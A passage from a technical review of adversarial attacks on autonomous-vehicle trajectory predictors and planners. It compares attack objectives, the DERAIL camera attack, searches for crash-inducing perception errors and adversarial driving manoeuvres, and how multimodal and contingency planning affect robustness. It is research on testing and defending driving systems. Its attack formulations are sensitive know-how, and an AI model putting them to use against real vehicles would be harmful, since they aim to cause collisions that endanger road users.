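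### Collisions that log replay creates

Both the AdvDO counts and the results after adversarial training come from log replay, so a car behind the ego vehicle can't react when a false conflict makes the ego vehicle brake.

Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 30 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s. A false conflict makes the ego vehicle brake at 6 m/s², and it stops after 18.75 metres. The driver behind has 48.75 metres to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and equally hard braking, they need 41.25 metres and stop with 7.5 metres to spare. In log replay, the same car keeps its speed and hits the ego vehicle 3.25 seconds after the braking began. A larger gap only delays the collision, provided the recording is long enough and the ego vehicle stays stopped.

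*SimNet* (2021) measured the size of this effect without any attack, by testing one planner in log replay and then among simulated cars that react to it:

| Errors by the same planner | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
| Ego vehicle too passive | 32 | 124 |

Nearly all rear collisions disappeared. In some of them, the ego vehicle had driven a little slower than in the recording, and the car behind had failed to adjust. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which most interventions during closed-loop simulation happened because other vehicles did not react, for instance when they drove straight into the ego vehicle.

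The last row of the table shows that log replay can also hide faults. The planner had learned to move off only after the car behind it started moving. In a recording that car always starts on time, but in reactive traffic it waits for the ego vehicle, so neither moves. Log replay could similarly misrepresent an attack that makes the ego vehicle stop for no reason, by recording a crash where real traffic would have a blocked lane.

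In one scene that Cao and colleagues describe, the attack forces the ego vehicle to stop and another car hits it from behind. Log replay can create this kind of collision because the car behind doesn't react to the stop. In a second scene, the ego vehicle has a side collision, which the missing reaction is less likely to explain. Cao and colleagues don't separate rear, side and front collisions in their counts, so we can't tell how many would remain if the following cars could brake. This problem affects the off-road counts less, because the ego vehicle leaves the road by its own steering.

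### Tests with reactive traffic

The simplest way to make traffic react is to give each car a rule for following the one in front. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later account of nuPlan, uses the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed from the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. This reduces false collisions and lets scenes run for longer. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, because their behaviour is harder to model. The basic model has no reaction time, so simulated drivers may avoid rear-end collisions that human drivers would not.

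*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these rule-following cars with learned ones to get more varied and realistic reactions. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested learned cars by making the ego vehicle depart from its recorded path. The learned cars hit it much less often than replayed cars did, but considerably more often than when it followed the recording. They had learned by imitating recorded traffic, where cars seldom behave so unexpectedly. Braking for a car that isn't cutting in would also be unexpected, so the simulated driver behind the ego vehicle may be least reliable when an attack succeeds. Realism scores alone aren't enough to choose a traffic model. MTR matched the recordings less closely than another model, CTG, but had fewer collisions with the ego vehicle when it left its recorded path.

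*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) attacks a recent planner, Plan-R1, in closed-loop simulation. Two nearby vehicles learn to box in the ego vehicle until it collides or nearly collides. In the examples shown, a version of Plan-R1 trained against such vehicles reacts earlier and avoids the danger. But these vehicles are real obstacles, and the planner could fail against them even with perfect forecasts, so the result doesn't show what a false forecast does.

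The tests that gave planners attacked forecasts used predictors from 2019 to 2021 (GRIP++, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer). More recent attack studies, such as the one on AutoBot and Wayformer, mostly did not include a planner, and Li and colleagues observed in 2026 that existing attacks focus on making forecasts less accurate. The studies with reactive traffic do not attack the forecasts. It is therefore not yet known how a current predictor and planner would drive under attack among cars that react.

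### What a test would need to compare

An ego vehicle that crashes during an attack might have crashed anyway. Running the same scene without the attack isn't enough to show that the forecast caused the crash, because the attacker also changes how a car actually moves. A car that drives half a metre closer to the ego vehicle leaves it less room, whatever the predictor forecasts. To separate the effect of this movement from the effect of the forecast, researchers can repeat the adversarial driving exactly but give the planner the true future paths of the attacker and other road users instead of a forecast.

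Running both kinds of driving with both kinds of input gives four counts. These are invented numbers of collisions in 150 scenes:

| | Planner receives the predictor's forecast | Planner receives the true future |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 6 | 3 |
| Adversarial driving | 14 | 5 |

The attack adds eight of the 14 collisions (14 − 6). It adds two even when the planner knows the future (5 − 3), so those two come from the altered driving itself. The other six of the eight come from the additional forecasting error. Three collisions occur even with normal driving and perfect knowledge, and those are caused by the planner or the simulation.

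A planner can fail often even without an attack. Bouzidi and colleagues found a 12 per cent collision rate with perfect forecasts and no attack, which is higher than the 7 in 150 (under 5 per cent) for Cao and colleagues' replanning planner under attack. The two rates come from different planners and different kinds of scene, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But they make it unsafe to assume that there would have been no collisions in the AdvDO scenes without the attack.

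| Study | Driving result under attack | Same scene without an attack | Adversarial driving with the true future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three cases, plus one with Apollo | Forecasts for the three cases | No |
| Cao and colleagues (AdvDO) | Counts for 150 scenes | No | No |
| Cao, Xu and colleagues | 10 collisions | A picture of one scene | No |
| Gibson and colleagues | One planned stop | Yes, the normal plan | No, but the other car drives normally |
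| Bouzidi and colleagues | None | 50 scenes | No, only normal driving with the true future |

None of these studies tested the planner on the adversarial driving while giving it the true future instead of a forecast. This omission matters least for Gibson and colleagues, whose attack leaves the other car's driving unchanged, so the normal plan is already a good comparison. It matters most for the AdvDO counts, because every scene includes a car on an altered path. Cao, Xu and colleagues partly make up for the missing test by comparing an ordinary predictor with an adversarially trained one while keeping the planner the same. But if the attacker computed a new path for each predictor, the driving differed as well as the forecast.

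The true-future control is easy to run in log replay because the other cars' movements are fixed in advance. In reactive traffic, there is no single true future to give the planner, because the car behind responds to what the ego vehicle does. Researchers could run the four-way comparison in log replay and count rear-end collisions separately. They could then rerun the scenes with rear-end collisions in reactive traffic, giving the driver behind a realistic reaction time, to see which of those crashes still happen.

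## What changes when the attacker targets the driving decision itself?

An attack aimed at the driving decision can cause many more collisions than one that only maximises a network's error. *Off the Rails* tested both kinds on the same four end-to-end planners, with equally small changes to the camera image. The planned path led to a collision in 26 to 51 per cent of scenes when the attack aimed to cause unsafe driving, and in 8 to 31 per cent when it maximised the error the network was trained to minimise. But those planners have no separate predictor, and many other attacks on the decision work by hiding a car from the sensors or driving a real car into the vehicle's path, so the success of such attacks isn't always evidence that false forecasts are dangerous.

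### Attack objectives, from forecast error to harm

Let $s_t$ be the path that the attacker's car originally took and $\tilde{s}_t$ the path it drives during the attack. Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the forecast made from the altered history, $\hat{s}^{0}_t$ the forecast made from the original history, and $e_t$ the position of the ego vehicle. For a predictor that outputs a single path, these are the main objectives, ordered by how close they come to the outcome:

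| What the attacker wants | Objective |
|---|---|
| A large forecast error | maximise $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert$ |
| An error in a chosen direction $r_t$ | maximise $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\hat{s}_t - s_t)\cdot r_t$ |
| A forecast that follows a chosen false path $g_t$ | minimise $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert \hat{s}_t - g_t\rVert$ |
| A false conflict | minimise $\min_t \lVert \hat{s}_t - e_t\rVert$ |
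| A missed conflict | minimise $\min_t \lVert \tilde{s}_t - e_t\rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert \hat{s}_t - \hat{s}^{0}_t\rVert$ |
| Bad driving by the ego vehicle | maximise $J(\tau^*(\hat{s}),\,\tilde{s})$ |

An attacker who maximises total error accepts whichever error is easiest to produce. If the attacker's car is in the lane to the left of the ego vehicle, the easiest error may be a forecast that the car will veer off the left side of the road, which gives the ego vehicle no reason to react. The attacker can rule this out by choosing the direction of the error, but a forecast lane change still has no effect if it happens 20 metres behind the ego vehicle.

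An attacker who chooses the whole false path can place the lane change just ahead of the ego vehicle. Schumann and colleagues credit this objective to Tan, Wang and Kantaros, and note that it often allows a narrower range of forecasts than other attacks do. The attacker also has to guess which false path will make the planner react.

The false-conflict objective uses the ego vehicle's position instead of a guess, and the forecast needs to meet the ego vehicle at only one moment. For the missed-conflict objective, the attacker's real path has to meet the ego vehicle while the forecast stays as it would have been in normal driving. Both objectives usually take the ego vehicle's path from a recording, so they don't account for how the ego vehicle might brake or swerve.

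An objective that includes the planner's cost $J$ accounts for the planner's response, because it scores the plan $\tau^*(\hat{s})$ against what the other road users actually do. An attacker who wants a crash can replace $J$ with the ego vehicle's smallest distance to any other road user, and one who wants to block the road can replace it with lost progress.

### Hiding a real collision from the predictor

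Schumann and colleagues introduced the table's missed-conflict objective, which they call a false negative collision attack. They tested it on Trajectron++ with the simulated left turns described earlier. The predictor received 12 past positions, sampled at ten per second, and produced 100 possible paths for the next 1.2 seconds. They trained it on both nuScenes and the simulator data, because a predictor trained only on left turns and waiting cars would have had trouble with other manoeuvres.

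The attacker changes the car's acceleration and steering under the limits described earlier (2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.9 metres for past positions). The curvature of the path can change by at most 0.05 per metre, and the total curvature cannot exceed 0.2 per metre, a minimum turning radius of 5 metres. Future positions have no distance limit in this attack because the car has to leave its original path to hit the ego vehicle.

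The largest shift in any past position averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres, depending on how the researchers applied the distance limit. Even so, about 72 per cent of the altered paths led to a collision, compared with about 2 per cent of the forecast paths.

Such a small shift suggests that the attack does little to deceive the predictor. The predictor received an almost normal history and made an almost normal forecast, and the attacking car then accelerated or steered into the ego vehicle's path. A driver who approached the junction normally and changed course at the last moment might cause nearly as many collisions, and no predictor that relies on past positions could foresee that. Schumann and colleagues do not report a test that combines the original history with an altered future, which would show how much the altered history contributes.

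They did not run a planner either, and 1.2 seconds leaves a planner little time to respond. If the ego vehicle started braking at 6 m/s² at the moment of the forecast, it would end up 4.3 metres behind its recorded position, about the length of a car. If it started braking half a second later, the difference would be only 1.5 metres. A fast planner might therefore avoid some of these collisions, but the experiment can't show how many.

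### Comparing objectives on one predictor

The same experiments compare an attack on total error with an attack that tries to create a false conflict. The table shows how often each produced forecast paths that hit the ego vehicle:

| Objective | What the attacker alters | ADE (m) | Forecast paths that hit the ego vehicle | Largest shift in past positions (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.115 | 1.5% | – |
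| Total error (ADE) | Past positions | 4.045 | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| False conflict | Past positions | 1.371 | 2.0% | 0.47 |
| Total error (ADE) | Acceleration and steering, with the future kept near the recorded path | 0.250 | 2.1% | 0.15 |
| False conflict | Acceleration and steering, with the future kept near the recorded path | 0.295 | 2.0% | 0.21 |

When the attacker could shift past positions freely, maximising the ADE raised it to 35 times its normal value, mostly by moving the forecasts to places where the ego vehicle wasn't. This roughly halved the share of forecast paths that hit the ego vehicle. The false-conflict attack caused a third as much error and nearly three times as many forecast collisions. No car could drive either kind of altered path, since both require average accelerations above 30 m/s².

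When the alterations were limited to ones a car could drive, the two objectives produced almost the same share of forecast collisions. Schumann and colleagues attribute the weak result for false conflicts partly to the left-turn scenario. When an attack can cause only a small error, a forecast turn that is slightly too wide or too sharp still passes close to the ego vehicle, so even an attack on the ADE produces some false conflicts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that false conflicts are hard to create in general. It also can't show which attack would cause more braking, because no planner was connected.

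### Calculating gradients through a planner

To target the planner's cost with gradients, an attacker has to work out how a small alteration $\Delta$ to the history changes the forecast, then the plan, and then the cost:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Delta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \tau^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \tau^*}{\partial \hat{s}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{s}}{\partial \Delta}.$$

The middle factor is often zero because of the decision thresholds described earlier. When it is zero, the gradient doesn't show the attacker that moving the forecast further would make the ego vehicle brake.

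Planners that choose among fixed candidate paths have the same problem, because a small change in the candidates' scores usually leaves the same one on top. *Off the Rails* gets round this by replacing the choice with a weighted average while it computes the attack. With $\tau^{(v)}$ for candidate $v$ and $\ell_v$ for its score, the average path is

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_v \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\beta \ell_u}}\,\tau^{(v)} .$$

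Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the planner gives a score of 2 to driving on and 1 to braking. Braking then has a weight of 0.27. If the attack raises braking's score to 1.1, its weight rises to 0.29, although the planner would still drive on. The attacker can use this small rise to work out which changes to the image favour braking. The researchers then test the finished attack on the real planner, which picks the highest-scoring candidate.

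Their attack, DERAIL, has three aims: to make the plan go further forward with little steering, to push it sideways, and to make it slow down abruptly. In the main experiment, it could change each pixel of the front camera image by about 3 per cent of the brightness range. The table gives the share of scenes in which the resulting plan caused a collision on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM:

| Planner | No attack | Attack maximises training error | Attack targets unsafe driving |
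|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

An attack that maximised GTRS-Dense's training error hardly changed its collision rate, but raised the share of plans that left the road from 1.0 to 10.7 per cent. Another attack, which tried to disrupt the network's internal description of the image as much as possible, lowered the collision rate to 5.7 per cent. A planner can therefore have a large training error, or a badly distorted internal description of the image, without heading for a collision more often.

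The researchers also compared the direction in which each attack changed the image with the direction that would most increase the risk of a collision. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the directions are unrelated. On two recorded drives, DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50. An attack that maximised the planner's training loss averaged −0.02 and −0.07, so any collisions it caused were largely a side effect.

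Even the aims within DERAIL partly conflict. In a separate test, removing the aim that encourages sudden braking raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 48.7 to 57.0 per cent, and slightly raised the rate for two of the other three planners. This makes sense because a plan that stops early is less likely to hit the car ahead. None of the three aims uses the positions of other road users, so DERAIL seems to cause collisions mainly by sending the ego vehicle forward on roads where something is usually ahead of it.

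The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of objective matters, but it can't show that errors in predicting other cars' motion caused the collisions. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense estimate the collision risk of each candidate, which requires some prediction of where other cars will go, but the attack also changes the planner's view of the road and the cars already there.

The equivalent test for motion prediction would attack a system with a separate predictor and planner twice, once to maximise the ADE and once to maximise the planner's cost, and count the collisions each time. None of the studies discussed here does this. Cao and colleagues ran planners on attacked forecasts, but they designed their attack to increase forecast error. If the gap in *Off the Rails* also exists for separate predictors, their collision counts understate what an attacker who targeted the planner could achieve.

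### Searching for the smallest dangerous error

An attacker without access to gradients can run the driving software repeatedly in simulation and keep the changes that make the driving worse. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, used such a search to find the most accurate input that still makes a planner crash. With $y$ for the true positions of the other cars, $\hat{y}$ for the detected ones and $m$ for a standard score of detection quality, they solve

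$$\max_{\hat{y}}\; m(\hat{y}, y)\quad\text{subject to the ego vehicle crashing}.$$

The search begins by making one car invisible for the whole scene. If this causes a crash, the search finds the shortest period of invisibility that still causes one. It then restores some of the missing detections, adds small errors in position and direction, and keeps a change if the detection score improves and the crash still happens.

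Sadeghi and colleagues tried this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one planner that optimises its path and another that follows a lane using the Intelligent Driver Model. They had first adjusted the system until it survived 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors in every scenario. The search still found crashes in all five:

| Scenario | Missed detections before refinement | Missed detections after refinement | Average position error after refinement (m) |
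|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 63 | 0.55 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 0.05 |
| Overtaking a stopped car | 63 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Turning right | 70 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Turning left | 48 | 1 | 0.12 |

In the left turn, the planner crashed after a single missed detection out of 384 and position errors averaging 12 centimetres. Most of the attacked inputs scored better than 99 per cent of the detector's ordinary results. The errors clustered when the ego vehicle was close to the car it would hit. The search added almost no error to most other cars, so an average over the whole scene hides errors like these.

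Adding small random changes to an attack usually prevented the crash, while the detection score stayed high. Random testing is therefore unlikely to find these inputs, and an attacker would have to reproduce one quite precisely.

The system had a detector, a simple tracker and a planner, but no learned predictor, so these are not attacks on forecasts. The other cars also repeated fixed paths while the ego vehicle replanned. The objective would suit forecasting well, though. An attacker could search for the smallest ADE that still leads to a crash:

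$$\min_{\hat{s}}\;\text{ADE}(\hat{s}, s)\quad\text{subject to the ego vehicle crashing}.$$

An attack on the driving decision itself would show directly how small a dangerous forecast error can be, though only for one planner and one scene. An attack that maximises the average displacement error (ADE) can't show this.

### Searching for dangerous manoeuvres

An attacker can also search for a way of driving that makes another car crash. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) tests this in CARLA on two open-source driving systems, openpilot, which assists a human driver, and Autoware, which is designed to drive by itself under certain conditions. The attacker tries to make the ego vehicle hit something other than the attacker's car, without drawing obvious blame. The attacker's car must therefore not hit anyone, and it must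 obey signals and speed limits, stay on the right side of the road and keep a safe distance.

At each step, the search tries several combinations of steering, throttle and braking, and measures how close each brings the ego vehicle to breaking a safety rule. For collisions, the measure is

$$\rho = \text{TTC} - \tau_{\min},$$

where TTC is the ego vehicle's time to collision and $\tau_{\min}$ the time it needs to react or stop. The search rewinds the simulation after each attempt, keeps the command that gives the lowest $\rho$, and continues until $\rho$ falls below zero or it runs out of steps. A search took about four minutes on average for openpilot and nine for Autoware.

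Song and colleagues found that the ego vehicle broke a safety rule in 341 of 7,000 tests. Openpilot did so in 219 of 2,000 (11 per cent) and Autoware in 122 of 5,000 (2.4 per cent). Almost three quarters of the violations ended in a collision with another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a fixed object.

Choosing commands by their effect on the ego vehicle helped the attacker, but it's unclear by how much. When the attacker's car drove without this guidance, Song and colleagues report violations in 1.4 per cent of tests, three and a half times fewer than with it. But they also give the figure as 16 out of 700, which is 2.3 per cent and would make the difference only about twofold. Guidance made little difference to collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, because Autoware's tracking missed small moving objects however the attacker drove. The attack would therefore not have caused these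 collisions.

Song and colleagues grouped the successful attacks into 28 manoeuvres and looked for the cause of each. Thirteen blocked the ego vehicle's view, and five exploited faults in planning. The other ten involved errors in perception, a category that includes misidentified objects, lost tracks and wrong forecasts. At most ten of the 28 can therefore be attacks on forecasting, and probably fewer are.

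In one case, a police car has stopped in Autoware's path, and the attacker's car, slightly ahead in the next lane, begins to cut in and then steers back. Autoware correctly detects both cars and predicts that the attacker will turn right. As the attacker passes the police car, Autoware transfers that prediction to the police car, expects it to move out of the way, and drives into it. Without the attacker's car, Autoware stopped in time. This is clearly a missed conflict, but it is with a car that the attacker never touches, and the ADE for the attacker's own car would not reveal it.

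Small differences in driving often make the manoeuvres fail. When the researchers varied each command by up to 5 per cent, the attacks worked only about a quarter of the time.

*D4+* (2025) also searches for manoeuvres that make an automated car crash. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the earlier simulations to choose what to try next. The attacker can vary acceleration and braking freely instead of choosing from fixed patterns. Like Song and colleagues' search, it looks for crashes whatever their cause, so a successful manoeuvre need not involve a wrong forecast.

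### Attacks by simulated traffic

A model that normally generates realistic traffic can also learn to attack. The attackers that box in the planner Plan-R1 in *World Models as Adversaries* come from the model that simulates how other road users will move. The researchers give each simulated vehicle a label, either background or attacker, and train the model so that vehicles with the attacker label drive in ways that hurt the planner. The planner then learns to cope with them. In simplified form, the two sides solve

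$$\max_{\text{planner}}\;\min_{\text{attackers}}\;U(\text{planner},\,\text{attackers}),$$

where $U$ rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road. The number of attackers per scene has a limit, and the planner may not move too far from its normal driving.

When two vehicles attack together, the training has to work out how much each contributed. It reruns the scene with one of them switched back to normal driving:

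$$\Delta_i = U(\text{all attackers except } i) - U(\text{all attackers}).$$

If the planner scores 0.9 when vehicle $i$ drives normally and 0.4 when it attacks, the drop of 0.5 is attributed to the vehicle. Comparing the two runs shows how much harm the vehicle's driving adds, but it doesn't separate the effect of a wrong forecast from the effect of a car being in the way. Separating them would require giving the planner the attacker's true future, as in the control described earlier.

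### A learned stand-in for the planner

For planners that take camera images, testing each possible manoeuvre takes a lot of computing, because every change to the traffic requires a new video. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, estimate that searching for 50 attacks this way would take about 4,300 hours on a graphics processor. They built a stand-in for the planner instead, which cut the search to about 30 hours.

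The stand-in keeps an exact copy of the part of the network that chooses the path. A small network placed before it takes the true positions and recent movements of nearby cars and learns to produce the same internal signals as the planner's camera system. Gradients can pass through both parts without any video. The attack then adjusts another car's acceleration and steering so that the car and the ego vehicle reach the same point on the ego vehicle's planned path at the same time. The stand-in replans as the attacker moves, so the attack accounts for the ego vehicle's reactions.

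Seyam and colleagues then check whether the ego vehicle could have escaped. With the attacker's path fixed, they look for a drivable path that starts after a one-second reaction time, stays on the road and keeps at least 4 metres from the attacker. They reject 15 per cent of the attacks because no such path exists. In the remaining scenes, a planner that knew the attacker's future could have avoided the collision, but this doesn't show that the ego vehicle's own planner would have done so with a perfect forecast.

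Training on 50 attacked scenes reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic video of collision scenarios. For SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, the rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. When DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. Many of the weaknesses the attacks exploit therefore seem specific to one planner, and an attacker with a poor copy of the victim's planner might miss them.

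Before any training, Seyam and colleagues examined DiffusionDrive's collisions on NeuroNCAP and found that the planner had detected the other car in 95.9 per cent of them. They call these planning failures, but a planner can detect a car and still forecast its path wrongly. The label would cover both a planner that wrongly predicted an oncoming car would stay in its lane and one that forecast the collision but failed to brake.

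## Does predicting several possible futures weaken the attack?

Predicting several futures can weaken an attack, but only if the planner uses them and one of them resembles what the other car does. Some planners act only on the most likely future, so the attacker only has to change which future the predictor ranks as most likely. No published experiment seems to attack a multimodal predictor and then drive with a planner known to use all of its futures. The evidence comes from worked examples, driving tests without an attacker, and attacks tested without a planner.

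### Planning with more than one future

Suppose the predictor outputs $K$ futures $\hat{s}^k$ with probabilities $p_k$. The simplest planner takes the most probable future and plans as if it were certain. With $J$ as the planning cost, two other planners use the whole set:

$$\tau_{\text{expected}} = \arg\min_\tau \sum_k p_k\,J(\tau,\hat{s}^k), \qquad \tau_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_\tau \max_k J(\tau,\hat{s}^k).$$

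The first minimises the average cost, weighted by probability, and the second minimises the cost in the worst future, however improbable that future is.

In the familiar example, a car slightly ahead in the next lane may cut in. For the ego vehicle, keeping speed has a cost of 100 if the car cuts in and 0 if it doesn't, while braking has a cost of 40 either way. The expected-cost planner brakes when the probability of a cut-in exceeds 0.4, because 0.4 × 100 = 40. The planner that considers only the most likely future brakes when the probability exceeds 0.5. The worst-case planner compares 100 with 40 and brakes whenever the forecast includes any cut-in.

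Suppose the car will stay in its lane, but an attack raises the forecast probability of a cut-in from 0.3 to 0.55. In a second scene, the car will cut in, but an attack lowers that probability from 0.7 to 0.2.

| Planner | False cut-in (0.3 → 0.55) | Hidden cut-in (0.7 → 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest future | Keeps speed → brakes | Brakes → keeps speed |
| Expected cost | Keeps speed → brakes | Brakes → keeps speed |
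| Worst case | Brakes → brakes | Brakes → brakes |

The false cut-in causes a needless stop, with a regret of 40. The hidden cut-in causes a collision that braking would have avoided, with a regret of 100 − 40 = 60. The forecast included the correct future in both scenes, but this protected only the worst-case planner, which also brakes when there is no attack.

If a weaker attack moves the probability of a cut-in to 0.45 in both scenes, the expected-cost planner brakes for both the false cut-in and the real one, while the likeliest-future planner keeps its speed in both. Because a collision has a higher cost than braking, minimising expected cost makes the ego vehicle easier to trick into braking unnecessarily but harder to trick into a crash.

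### Postponing the decision

All three planners commit to one path, although the ego vehicle will get a new forecast a moment later. Contingency planning takes advantage of that new forecast by keeping the first part of the plan the same for every predicted future and preparing a separate continuation for each. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) credits Hardy and Campbell with an early version from 2013 and describes later planners that apply the idea to multimodal predictions.

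Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *LookOut*, choose the shared first action $u$ by solving

$$\min_u\Big[\max_k J(u,\hat{s}^k) + \sum_k p_k \min_{v} J(v,\hat{s}^k)\Big],$$

where $v$ is a continuation that starts where $u$ ends. The maximum means that the first action, which lasts about a second, has to be safe in every forecast future. After that, the planner weights the cost of the best continuation for each future by its probability.

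To see how this helps, give the ego vehicle a third option. It can ease off the accelerator for a second at a cost of 5, then carry on at no further cost if the car stays in its lane or brake at a cost of 40 if it cuts in. Keeping speed for that second would leave too little room to brake. With $p$ as the probability of a cut-in, easing off has an expected cost of $5 + 40p$:

| Probability of a cut-in | Keep speed | Brake now | Ease off, then decide |
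|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 40 | 17 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 40 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 40 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 13 |

Easing off is the best option at all four probabilities, so neither attack changes what the ego vehicle does in the next second. To change that, an attacker would have to push the probability below about 0.08 or above 0.875. A planner that must commit to one path can't benefit in the same way, because it has to decide now whether to brake after easing off.

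The delay helps only if the next forecast is better. If the attacker keeps the forecasts wrong, the ego vehicle may ease off again or make the wrong decision a second later. The vehicle also weights a collision beyond the first second by its probability, so an attack that makes the collision look very unlikely can keep the vehicle from reacting until there is little room left to brake.

Cui and colleagues tested their contingency planner without an attack, in simulated scenes based on difficult real drives. The simulated road users reacted when the ego vehicle departed from the recording. The ego vehicle collided in 7.93 per cent of simulations with the contingency planner and in 12.80 per cent with an expected-cost planner that used the same predictor but committed to one path. It also travelled further on average with the contingency planner, 62.7 metres against 55.9. The percentages are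 consistent with 164 simulations per planner, which would mean 13 collisions against 21.

When they replaced the predicted probabilities with equal ones, the collision rate rose only to 9.15 per cent, or 15 collisions on the same assumption. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests the planner can cope with poor probabilities. But equal probabilities are a much weaker test than probabilities chosen by an attacker, because they never make the dangerous future look less likely than the others.

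Bouzidi and colleagues' RBMPCC, described earlier, is also a contingency planner. It had fewer collisions than MPCC, but planning for several futures can't be the only reason, because it also did better than MPCC with a perfect forecast, which contains only one future.

More recent planners use variations of this scheme. *CogDrive* (2025) plans a short emergency trajectory meant to be safe in every predicted future, and a longer one for when it is clear which future is happening. *CoPlanner* (2025) samples several short-term futures and several continuations of each, then looks for a plan that works across the continuations. Any safety guarantee in such a scheme covers only the predicted futures.

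### What best-of-K error hides

The attacks in the example move probability between two paths without changing the paths themselves. Suppose that, whatever the car does, the matching path has an ADE of 0.2 metres and the other path an ADE of 1.6 metres. The usual ways of scoring the forecast then give very different results:

| Error measure (m) | False cut-in | Hidden cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| ADE of the likeliest path | 0.2 → 1.6 | 0.2 → 1.6 |
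| ADE averaged by probability | 0.62 → 0.97 | 0.62 → 1.32 |
| Best-of-two ADE | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

Neither attack changes the best-of-two error, even though one causes a needless stop and the other a collision. On a benchmark that reports only best-of-K error, this predictor would therefore appear completely robust to both.

The error of the most likely path rises eightfold, but that increase can be misleading too. The worst-case planner brakes before and after both attacks, and the contingency planner eases off every time, so the larger error does not immediately change what either planner does. Similarly, if the other car could go straight or turn left, away from the ego vehicle, an attack that makes the turn look more likely could add many metres to the error of the most likely path without giving any planner a reason to brake.

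The Brier-minFDE does reflect the shift, because it penalises a low probability on the best path. Its penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.30 for the false cut-in and to 0.64 for the hidden one. But it doesn't account for the planner's threshold. If the car stays in its lane, raising the probability of a cut-in from 0.05 to 0.35 adds 0.12 to the penalty without changing the decision of either the likeliest-future planner or the expected-cost planner. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.42 adds only 0.03 but makes the expected-cost planner brake.

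### Attacks on multimodal predictors

Zhang and colleagues attacked one multimodal predictor, Trajectron++, and kept only its most probable path. On Apolloscape, attacks aimed sideways moved that path by an average of 4.14 metres to the left or 3.69 metres to the right, compared with 2.65 and 2.38 metres for GRIP++, which outputs a single path. One possible reason is that the attack sometimes makes a different manoeuvre the most probable, so the scored path jumps to another lane while a discarded path stays close to the true one. Scoring the discarded paths too would show how often this happened. Their three planner cases all use GRIP++, so they don't show whether predicting several futures would have helped.

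*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports one ADE for each predictor. An attack raised LaneGCN's ADE from 1.32 to 5.17 metres. The figures for Trajectron++, 2.69 and 6.81 metres, are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues for nuScenes with a map, so they don't appear to be independent evidence.

The defence that Jiao and colleagues propose is more closely tied to decisions than the ADE is. It classifies sideways movement as going forward, moving left or moving right. If an attack changes the predicted category, the training puts extra weight on correcting that error. This might make it harder to change the predicted manoeuvre, which the attacker in the cut-in example needs to do.

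In their work on adversarial training, Cao, Xu and colleagues first write the attack as a search for the alteration $\delta$ that maximises the best-of-K error:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\min_{k}\;\lVert \hat{s}^k(\delta) - s\rVert^2 .$$

To succeed, the attacker has to move even the closest predicted path away from the true one. This is hard, but the criterion doesn't count the attacks in the cut-in example, because shifting probability between fixed paths leaves the minimum error unchanged.

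They then replace this objective because the predictor turns randomly drawn codes into paths, and the randomness makes it hard to calculate which alteration increases the error. Their attack instead fixes the code at its average value and maximises the error of the single resulting path. It therefore doesn't try to change how the predictor divides probability between futures either.

Schumann and colleagues instead average the error and the share of collisions over all 100 paths that Trajectron++ samples. In their attack to conceal a collision, only about 1.8 per cent of those paths showed a collision, barely more than without an attack.

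With the costs in the cut-in example, a collision probability of 1.8 per cent gives keeping speed an expected cost of 1.8, compared with 40 for braking. The expected-cost planner would brake only if a collision cost more than about 56 times as much as braking. A worst-case planner would brake if even one of the 100 paths showed a collision, but the average doesn't show how many scenes contain such a path. Most scenes might have one or two, or a few scenes might have dozens and the rest none. Since the normal forecasts contain almost as many colliding paths, a planner that reacted to so few would probably also brake for many ordinary left turns.

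AdvDO comes closest to a direct test. Cao and colleagues attacked two probabilistic predictors and connected two planners to them, but they don't state whether the planners received one forecast path or several, or how the planners used the probabilities. Their collision counts therefore can't show whether planning for several futures reduces the harm.

A direct test would give the same attacked forecasts to planners that differ only in how they use the predicted futures. It would also need to record whether each forecast still included the other car's real manoeuvre, and with what probability. Without that record, it would be unclear whether a crash happened because the forecast left out the real manoeuvre or because the planner ignored it.

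### When the right future is missing

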